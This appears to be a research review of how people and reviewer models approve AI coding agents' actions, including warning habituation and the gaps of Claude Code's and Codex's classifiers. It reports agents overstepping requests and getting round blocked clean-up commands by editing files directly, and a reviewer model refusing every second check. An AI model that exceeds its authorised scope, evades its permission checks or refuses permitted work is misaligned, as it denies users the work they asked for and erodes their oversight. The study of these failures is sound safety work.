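There is still little field evidence on AI-assisted triage. The largest study here followed 45 analysts at one centre for ten months and collected the 3,090 questions they asked GPT-4, now an old model. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that 31% of the questions were about understanding a command and 22% were about writing or editing text. *REFINE* (2026) similarly summarises work by Singh and colleagues as showing that analysts mainly wanted help with understanding, not a decision about the alert. This suggests that an approver might value a plain explanation of a command at least as much as a risk estimate, though the help people ask for may not improve their decisions.

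In a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, summaries that an AI model wrote alone often omitted critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model could save effort and were easier to read. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes putting an AI assistant into a working centre, cites the study.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) studied 12 staff at a working centre, who made the right decision in 83% of cases but rarely gave the correct justification. When a scorer is trained on approvers' past decisions, the reasons they typed in may therefore be unreliable. An approver who is right for the wrong reason may also be wrong about the next similar-looking request.

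### Replacing a severity score with a probability

Security teams also have to decide which known flaws in their software to fix first. They usually rely on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score most teams see doesn't change when attackers start using a flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, and updates that estimate daily. EPSS is the closest working example of replacing a severity label with a probability that its makers check against outcomes.

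*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which introduced the first version, compares such scores by two measures. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule tells the team to fix. Efficiency is the share of flaws selected by the rule that attackers exploit, which is the positive predictive value under another name. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, compared the third version of EPSS with a rule based on severity at the same coverage:

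| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fix those with high severity scores | 58.1% | about 82% |
| Fix those with high EPSS probabilities | 7.3% | about 82% |

Suppose attackers exploit 300 of 10,000 flaws. Both rules would cover about 246 of them, but the team would have to fix 5,810 flaws under the severity rule and 730 under the probability rule. Switching to the probability rule would therefore raise efficiency from about 4% to 34%. The difference matters because teams can't fix everything. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws per month.

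The severity rule is still popular enough that EPSS's developers use it as their benchmark. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS Version 4* calculates that fixing every flaw rated 7 or higher would mean fixing 50.7% of about 239,000 scored flaws.

The comparison favours EPSS somewhat, because coverage counts every exploited flaw equally, however much damage it allows. EPSS does not estimate damage, and *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that it also ignores an organisation's existing protections. A team that used only EPSS could fix a minor flaw that is likely to be exploited before a severe one that is unlikely to be. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) says that defenders often combine the two scores. A gate should similarly combine probability with severity.

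EPSS also shows that defining and observing the predicted outcome takes a lot of work. The first version predicted exploitation within a year of a flaw's publication. Users found this impractical because they plan repairs about a month ahead, so the second version switched to 30 days. The developers get evidence of exploitation from networks of sensors and decoy computers, which recorded attacks on 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws over six and a half years. These sensors mostly recognise known attack patterns, so they can miss other attacks.

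This arrangement largely avoids the selective labels problem. When one company fixes a flaw, attackers keep trying to exploit it elsewhere, and the sensors keep recording their attempts. A vetoed deletion leaves no such evidence, because it would have happened once, in one place. Developers could pool the results of common commands across many customers, but those results wouldn't show whether a particular user wanted `export-v2` deleted.

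Most of the published figures for EPSS measure how well it ranks flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives the fifth version a score of 0.633 on data from May 2026, compared with 0.514 for the fourth and about 0.025 for random guessing. Halving every probability would leave these scores unchanged. The evidence therefore supports using a scorer to choose which actions people see, as Meta's RADAR does, more than showing people "2%" beside each action.

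### How quickly people stop seeing a warning

Habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, can begin almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain imaging and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning and fell further with later exposures.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed habituation over a longer period. They scanned the brains of 15 people for half an hour on each of five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each person saw each of 40 warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe the warning's content was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed. The polymorphic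 warnings gained a symbol or a red background, or they shook or grew as they appeared.

Attention declined within each day and only partly recovered overnight, so it also declined across the week. The average number of places where people's eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed.

Participants in the scanner saw 260 images a day and had no reason to act on any of them, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. They asked students to install and rank three apps a day on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on the rule that they must reject any app requesting one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The warning always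 looked the same for one group, while its appearance kept changing for the other.

At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, the group with the constant warning rejected 55% and the group with the changing warning rejected 76%. Rejections fell even though the 102 students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, a number an approver can see in a few minutes.

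Some of the decline may have causes other than habituation. Students who installed a forbidden app saw nothing bad happen, so they may have learned that the rule didn't matter much. The analysis also counted only forbidden apps, so it can't show whether the changing warnings put people off safe apps too. And 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, a far higher share than an approver is likely to see. Still, the students needed no expertise to spot the problem, only to read a short list, and by the end many either weren't reading it or no longer cared.

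Rest also seemed to help in the field. The odds that a student rejected a forbidden app were about twice as high after a break of at least a day, although the estimate was only just significant. Turan's simulated approver never recovers, so it probably gets worse faster than a real approver who has nights and weekends off.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which people who had got used to ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. A coding agent's prompt to delete a shared branch usually looks just like its prompt to run a test, so each routine approval may make it easier to approve a dangerous request. Adding a risk estimate helps little if nearly every prompt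 shows "0.3%" in the same place. A gate could use a different layout and a different way of answering only for the few requests with a high expected loss.

### Changing behaviour without improving understanding

People heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and fraudulent sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past warnings about insecure connections more often, especially in Chrome, where they did so about 70% of the time.

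A browser shows this last kind of warning when it can't confirm that a connection is private. Sometimes an attacker is intercepting the traffic, but often someone has set up the website badly. Google's researchers tried to write a version that people would understand, or that would at least get them to turn back if they didn't (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They replaced technical terms with short, plain sentences. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

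They tested understanding with 7,537 responses to one-question surveys. Asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email, 49.2% of people who saw the new text correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over "Your computer might get malware", compared with 37.7% of those who saw Chrome's old text. But guessing would have produced 50%. The new text also didn't help people work out which data was at risk. Most thought that ignoring a warning on their bank's website would also expose other data, such as documents on their computer.

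For behaviour, the researchers gave four versions to users of test releases of Chrome and recorded how often people turned back:

| Text | Design | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the design. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. Habituation may have been weaker here because most users saw no more than one such warning a month. The yellow background, which the researchers had considered because the colour signals a hazard, did worse than grey, which is another reason to doubt that an amber mark will do much by itself.

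Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they don't know whether people became better at deciding or just more cautious. The difference would matter a lot when people approve agent actions. Suppose a design with a bright No button raised vetoes by 27 percentage points for harmful and harmless actions alike. Among 1,000 requests, 5 of them harmful, it would prevent about 1.4 harmful actions and stop about 270 harmless ones. Using the earlier figures of 960 minutes lost to a harmful approval and 10 to a needless veto, it would save about 1,300 minutes and waste about 2,700. If 20 requests were harmful instead of 5, it would save about twice as much time as it wasted. It therefore makes sense to push approvers towards No when a request's estimated risk is above the break-even point. The software could use the estimate to choose the layout even if the approver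 never sees it.

### Missing what is rarely there

People can also miss things because they are rare, even when trying to find them. This is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

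Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. They may have been more alert because they knew it was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

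People miss very rare targets even more often. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Some rare items may also have been harder to recognise because players had seldom seen them.

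Researchers describe these results with two quantities. Sensitivity, *d′*, is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence they need before they report one. If *h* is the share of targets a person reports and *f* the share of empty images in which they wrongly report one, then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)  and  c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose people miss 7% of targets and raise false alarms on 10% of empty images, which gives a *d′* of 2.76. If targets become rare and they miss 30% with the same *d′*, their false alarms fall to about 1.3%. They can see as well as before, but they have become more reluctant to say that something is there.

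*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report them, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ clearly from novices. The shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the average shift is probably somewhat overestimated.

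Some reluctance is sensible. When harm is rarer, an approver should need stronger evidence before a veto. But the costs matter as well. The best rule is to veto when the evidence is more than

((1 − p) / p) × (V / H)

times as likely to appear with a harmful action as with a harmless one. If half of all actions are harmful and both errors cost the same, this equals 1. If 1% are harmful and a harmful approval costs 96 times as much as a needless veto, it is 1.03. The approver in the second case should be about as ready to veto as the one in the first, although the experiments suggest that they would be much less so. At 0.1% the figure is about 10, so more reluctance would be justified, but the approver could still overdo it.

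In the earlier example, 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful. An approver who saw every action would be searching for something about as rare as the items that players of the baggage game mostly missed. The sensitive filter would raise the share of harmful requests among those the approver sees to about 1%, and the selective one would raise it to 17%. This supports the earlier suggestion that a stricter filter could raise an approver's catch rate, apart from any effect on fatigue. But the evidence comes from searching pictures, which is a different task from reading a command.

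Approvers also get less feedback than most people in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because this taught them how rare targets were. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even start to report more targets as targets become rarer. Approvers seldom learn whether a veto was right, but they may still learn that harmful actions are rare if the agent carries on without trouble after every Yes.

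Researchers agree less about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often knew a target was there but had answered too quickly, and that they could catch the mistake if the software let them correct their last response. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention. In their experiment, 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images. Giving approvers a few seconds to cancel a Yes would help with hasty answers but probably not with mind wandering, since someone who isn't paying attention won't notice the mistake.

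The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that raised the detection of rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but this also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explores the related idea of planting test items.

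A risk estimate could work similarly without any planted items. If people set their criterion by how common they expect targets to be, a calibrated estimate of 4% could make an approver more willing to veto a request when nearly all the others are rated 0.1%. The students in Spain and Bliss's experiment behaved this way when the aid's stated confidence rose, though they also raised more false alarms.

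## What people do when asked to approve agent actions

Radiologists and players of a baggage-screening game often miss things that rarely appear, and people who approve agents' actions seem to do the same. For research published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

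The testers vetoed 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer model that decides in place of the user in auto mode, blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands each stopped that the other let through, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Tester vetoed | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

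Stopping every command that either the tester or the classifier rejected would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier caught alone. Testers vetoed 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a veto could have caught something the classifier missed.

They also did worse as sessions went on, vetoing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through them faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, or how many testers were in each group. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Turan's simulated approver catches 20% even at its highest fatigue level, which is more than these testers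 caught early in a session.

The test environment probably made people less careful than they would be at work, because a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. It's unclear how well they could understand the commands, since they are described as professional testers in the article but as developers in a chart from Anthropic. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default.

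A more basic gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers vetoed harmless commands. If they vetoed 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code users veto requests in general, their sensitivity (*d′*) would be about 0.8, compared with 2.8 for the people searching images in the earlier example. A figure that low would mean that most testers barely distinguished the dangerous command from the rest, perhaps because they didn't read it, and not just that rarity made them reluctant to veto. If they didn't read it, approvers might not read a risk estimate in the same small print either.

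Anthropic doesn't mention any risk estimate, severity label or warning on the prompts, so the 13.6% seems to come from people who had to recognise the danger from the command alone. We can't tell from it how they would have done with an estimate.

### Approving 97% of actions and rejecting 39% of plans

Anthropic's usage data are consistent with these findings but harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many people approve action requests by reflex and look more carefully at plans.

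Like hospital override rates, the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of all actions. Claude Code's users veto about 300 in 10,000, so at that rate of harm, nearly all of their vetoes must have some other reason, such as a change of mind or a better way to do the job.

The 97% figure also leaves out many actions that users are never asked to approve. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. According to The Decoder, new users let every action run in about 20% of sessions, and people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Users would have approved nearly all the requests that these settings remove, so 97% probably understates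 how readily they let the agent act.

People can reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with safety. It might be incomplete, too elaborate or aimed at the wrong problem, and asking for a better one is cheap before any work has started. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working:

| Reason for stepping in | Developers who chose it |
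|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than requested | 51% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

A user can spot a misunderstanding or a clumsy approach much more easily in a plan than in a single command. Plans also group related steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly recommends letting people review related changes together once the work is finished, which it calls batch review. The 39% does at least show that Claude Code's users don't accept everything the agent proposes.

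### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

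These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm, and the systems flag every harmful session. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked action makes a flag more likely, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally dangerous.

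Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may include more work that can go badly wrong. But auto mode allows longer uninterrupted runs, which give the agent more chances to do damage in each session. The grading model might also miss the same harms that the classifier missed. The comparison points in the same direction as the experiment, but it doesn't measure how much harm people would avoid by switching modes.

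### An assistant that oversteps

Yan tested how people who don't work in software decide whether to approve actions that need no technical knowledge. In August 2026, 113 participants each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and wrapping up a trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's request, and seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond it.

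One group of 34 people approved or vetoed every action. For another group of 44, a model let eight actions run and asked the person about the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. The remaining 35 people first wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act.

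People who decided on every action stopped 59.6% of the overreach, while those who relied on rules written in advance stopped 39.6%. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules also stopped 14.5 points less than the model-assisted design, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules did little because most of them settled nothing. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. They were also more likely to approve each of the seven actions than people who had written no rules:

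| Action beyond the request | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
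| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Selection explains only part of this gap, since people who chose "never" got no request to veto. Even if we count every automatic block as a veto, 60% of the overreach went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Choosing "ask" may make people feel they have already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't show why they approved more. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Among the first 94 participants, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points.

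Participants also often approved kinds of action that they had said, before the simulated day, they would not allow. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group got a request for a kind of overreach they had said they would "never" allow, and they approved 24 of those requests. All three groups felt about equally in control. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, similarly found that lapses often happen without the user noticing. Asking approvers how well they are doing is therefore a poor way to evaluate a gate.

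### Why the veto rates differ so much

The people who decided on every action in Yan's experiment vetoed more than four times as large a share of bad requests as Anthropic's testers. Two other studies also got much higher rates than Anthropic did:

| Study | Share of requests that were bad | What people knew | Bad requests vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Someone was evaluating them, but not on what | 13.6% |
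| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | Their task was to review an agent's actions | 45% |
| Yan, asked about everything | 39% | Their job was to supervise "a new assistant" | 59.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | They had to spot threats | About 66% |

These results are compatible. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include dozens of harmless ones, and they had other work to do. Yan's participants only had to judge 18 requests, seven of which deserved a veto. They had also just answered questions about whether an assistant should read their messages or buy things without permission, which probably made them more alert. "Read your private messages" is also easier to judge than a shell command.

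The two experiments also measured different things. Anthropic counted approvals of commands it considered clearly dangerous, while Yan counted approvals of actions outside the request. Some of those actions might reasonably be welcome, such as buying $12 travel insurance that the person hadn't thought of. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport. So we can't treat every approval in Yan's experiment as a mistake or every veto as harm prevented.

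Having more bad requests doesn't guarantee a high veto rate, however. Hossain and colleagues used the highest share, but people who saw an ordinary prompt still approved 55% of the unsafe requests. In two-thirds of those requests, the problem lay in earlier steps that the prompt didn't show, as in the example of the report for the auditor. Other groups of 20 people judged the same requests with more information:

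| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact tool settings | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

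Most of the improvement came from showing people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence as well reduced unsafe approvals further, but this could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. None of the prompts showed a risk score or a verdict, so people improved by seeing what the action would do.

Compared with the short description, the fullest prompt prevented 31 more unsafe approvals per 100 unsafe requests, but it led to 6 more needless vetoes per 100 legitimate requests and took about 17 seconds longer per request. Using the costs from the branch-deletion example, the fullest prompt would be worth using if more than about 0.3% of requests were harmful. This assumes people would read it as carefully in everyday work as they did in a study where half of the requests were malicious.

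### How developers decide what to read

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't much more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approve some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. An approver can read a code change and reread it later, but has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work.

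Developers who worried more about the risks weren't reliably more careful either. Most of the developers were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets (68%) and unsafe commands (62%), but the more concerned ones were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which was relevant because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less review than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

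These are self-reported habits, from the 203 responses left after the researchers screened 583 for careless, duplicate or automated answers. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible. Some developers rely on other checks, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found four kinds of oversight among developers: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Someone who intends to review the result can reasonably approve a code edit quickly. But a later review can't undo a command that leaks a password, and may not even detect it, because the leak may leave no trace in the code.

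Watching closely has drawbacks too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent on websites designed to manipulate users, for example with pre-ticked boxes. The agent avoided more of the tricks when supervised, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental workload rose.

When people have more requests than they can read, they look for signs of which ones deserve attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. Most look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) and at unexpected requests (64%). They are more willing to approve actions with a limited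 scope, and less willing to approve actions that don't fit the task. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" about permissions after many similar requests, despite having worried about them at first.

A command's appearance can mislead approvers who look for warning signs. In the browser game that Wauters analysed, players vetoed `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. They approved the routine-looking `npm run analyze` 65% of the time, although in the game it ran a script that sent data to an outside address, and the script's text was visible just above the prompt. Real prompts often show less than the game did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had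 let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, with some cases counted in both groups.

An estimate based on what a command would do could correct both of the players' errors, if they looked at it. It would help less with `cat ~/.zshrc`, the command that divided players most. This command displays a personal settings file, and 46% of players approved it. Some programmers keep passwords in that file, so the same command can be harmless for one person and a leak for another. Approvers usually know whether their own file contains passwords, but a scorer that hasn't read the file can only give an average risk across the two cases.

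## How current agents divide approval between models and people

When Claude Code or Codex needs approval for an action, it can now send the request to a reviewer model instead of a person. The person sets limits beforehand and handles some of the actions that the model rejects.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode has been Claude Code's default on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In this mode, the program first applies any rules the user or employer has set, but ignores permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as one that covers every Python command. The agent can then read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without review. Anthropic reasons that programmers can inspect those edits later in the version history. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes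 to files elsewhere, goes to a classifier.

The classifier is a language model that makes up to two checks. It first decides whether to block the action, answering only "yes" or "no", and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is "no", the action runs. Otherwise, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it answers.

The sensitive and selective filters compared earlier used the error rates of the first check and of both checks. The second check also misses more of the synthetic attempts to leak data:

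| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from employees' sessions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's exact actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because a persuasive one might influence the classifier's decision, and the tool output because it could contain planted instructions. For example, if an agent tries to cancel job 4127, the classifier doesn't have the earlier list that showed whose job it was. Anthropic has since added a few facts to the classifier's input, such as whether the destination of a code upload is public.

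When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the program stops. Anthropic has designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

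In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

AmPermBench tests how reviewers handle this kind of uncertainty. Its 128 requests ask an agent to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up files or branches, and many don't make clear which of these the agent may touch. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets.

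Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing files directly. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues note that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they used deliberately ambiguous requests.

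Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent, Qwen Code. They then added a sentence stating the limits of each request (for instance, that the agent could delete only Alex's files from one part of the project) and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

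| Actions approved | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope, original request | 54% | 93% | 80% |
| Permitted, original request | 63% | 90% | 69% |
| Out of scope, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted, limits stated | 98% | 97% | 98% |

With the original requests, none of the reviewers approved in-scope actions significantly more often than out-of-scope ones, so approval was almost no evidence that an action was in scope.

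For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the tool outputs contained the rule that excluded them. A reviewer can't apply a rule it hasn't seen, but it can block an action when it is unsure whether the action is allowed. Anthropic tells its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, so the classifier arguably should have blocked more of these actions. It blocked many actions, but it blocked permitted ones nearly as often as out-of-scope ones.

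More capable reviewer models did not solve this. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in all 197 of its second checks, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 only because of these refusals, which also raised needless blocks in a separate set of 224 permitted actions from 23 to 134.

Tool outputs also didn't help overall until the limits were explicit. With explicit limits, adding tool outputs reduced the share of out-of-scope actions missed from 9% to 2% in a common test of nine models. For job cancellations, the share fell from 60% to 4% because the outputs showed whose job each number referred to. Hiding tool outputs from the classifier, as Anthropic does, therefore measurably increases the share of out-of-scope actions missed, at least in this kind of task.

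The agents also did better with clear limits. None of the three proposed an out-of-scope action when they repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence. But Yang and colleagues wrote those sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct, whereas a real user would sometimes forget a condition. The figures for Claude Code also vary between runs. Its classifier judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

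Yang and colleagues did not test human approvers. The person who wrote a request would usually know whose files they meant, but could catch the mistake only if the approval prompt showed who owned the files.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, which limits the folders an agent can change and, by default, its access to the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. When the agent asks to act outside it, Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

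Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7. The agent finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other 3. In manual mode, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

In this arrangement, the user mainly sees actions that the reviewer model has already rejected. They can correct a needless block, but they cannot veto a harmful action that the model approved. If 5 of the 713 approved actions were harmful, even a perfectly attentive user would catch none of them before they ran.

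Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer sees tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up further facts without changing anything. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the action again and can deny it again.

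In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections across three types of attack. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Anthropic collected its 52 cases of overreach from real sessions, so these figures don't show which reviewer is better.

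### Separate ratings for risk and authorisation

The Codex reviewer separately rates an action's risk, from low to critical, and how clearly the user authorised it. Yang and colleagues describe the risk rating as a measure of potential impact, which makes it closer to severity than to probability.

Yang and colleagues recorded how these ratings led to decisions on 84 out-of-scope actions:

| Codex's ratings | Original request | Limits stated |
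|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 74 approved, 0 blocked | 6 approved, 0 blocked |
| Low authorisation, medium risk | 3 approved, 0 blocked | 16 approved, 14 blocked |
| Low authorisation, high risk | 0 approved, 7 blocked | 0 approved, 46 blocked |
| Authorisation not rated, high risk | none | 0 approved, 2 blocked |

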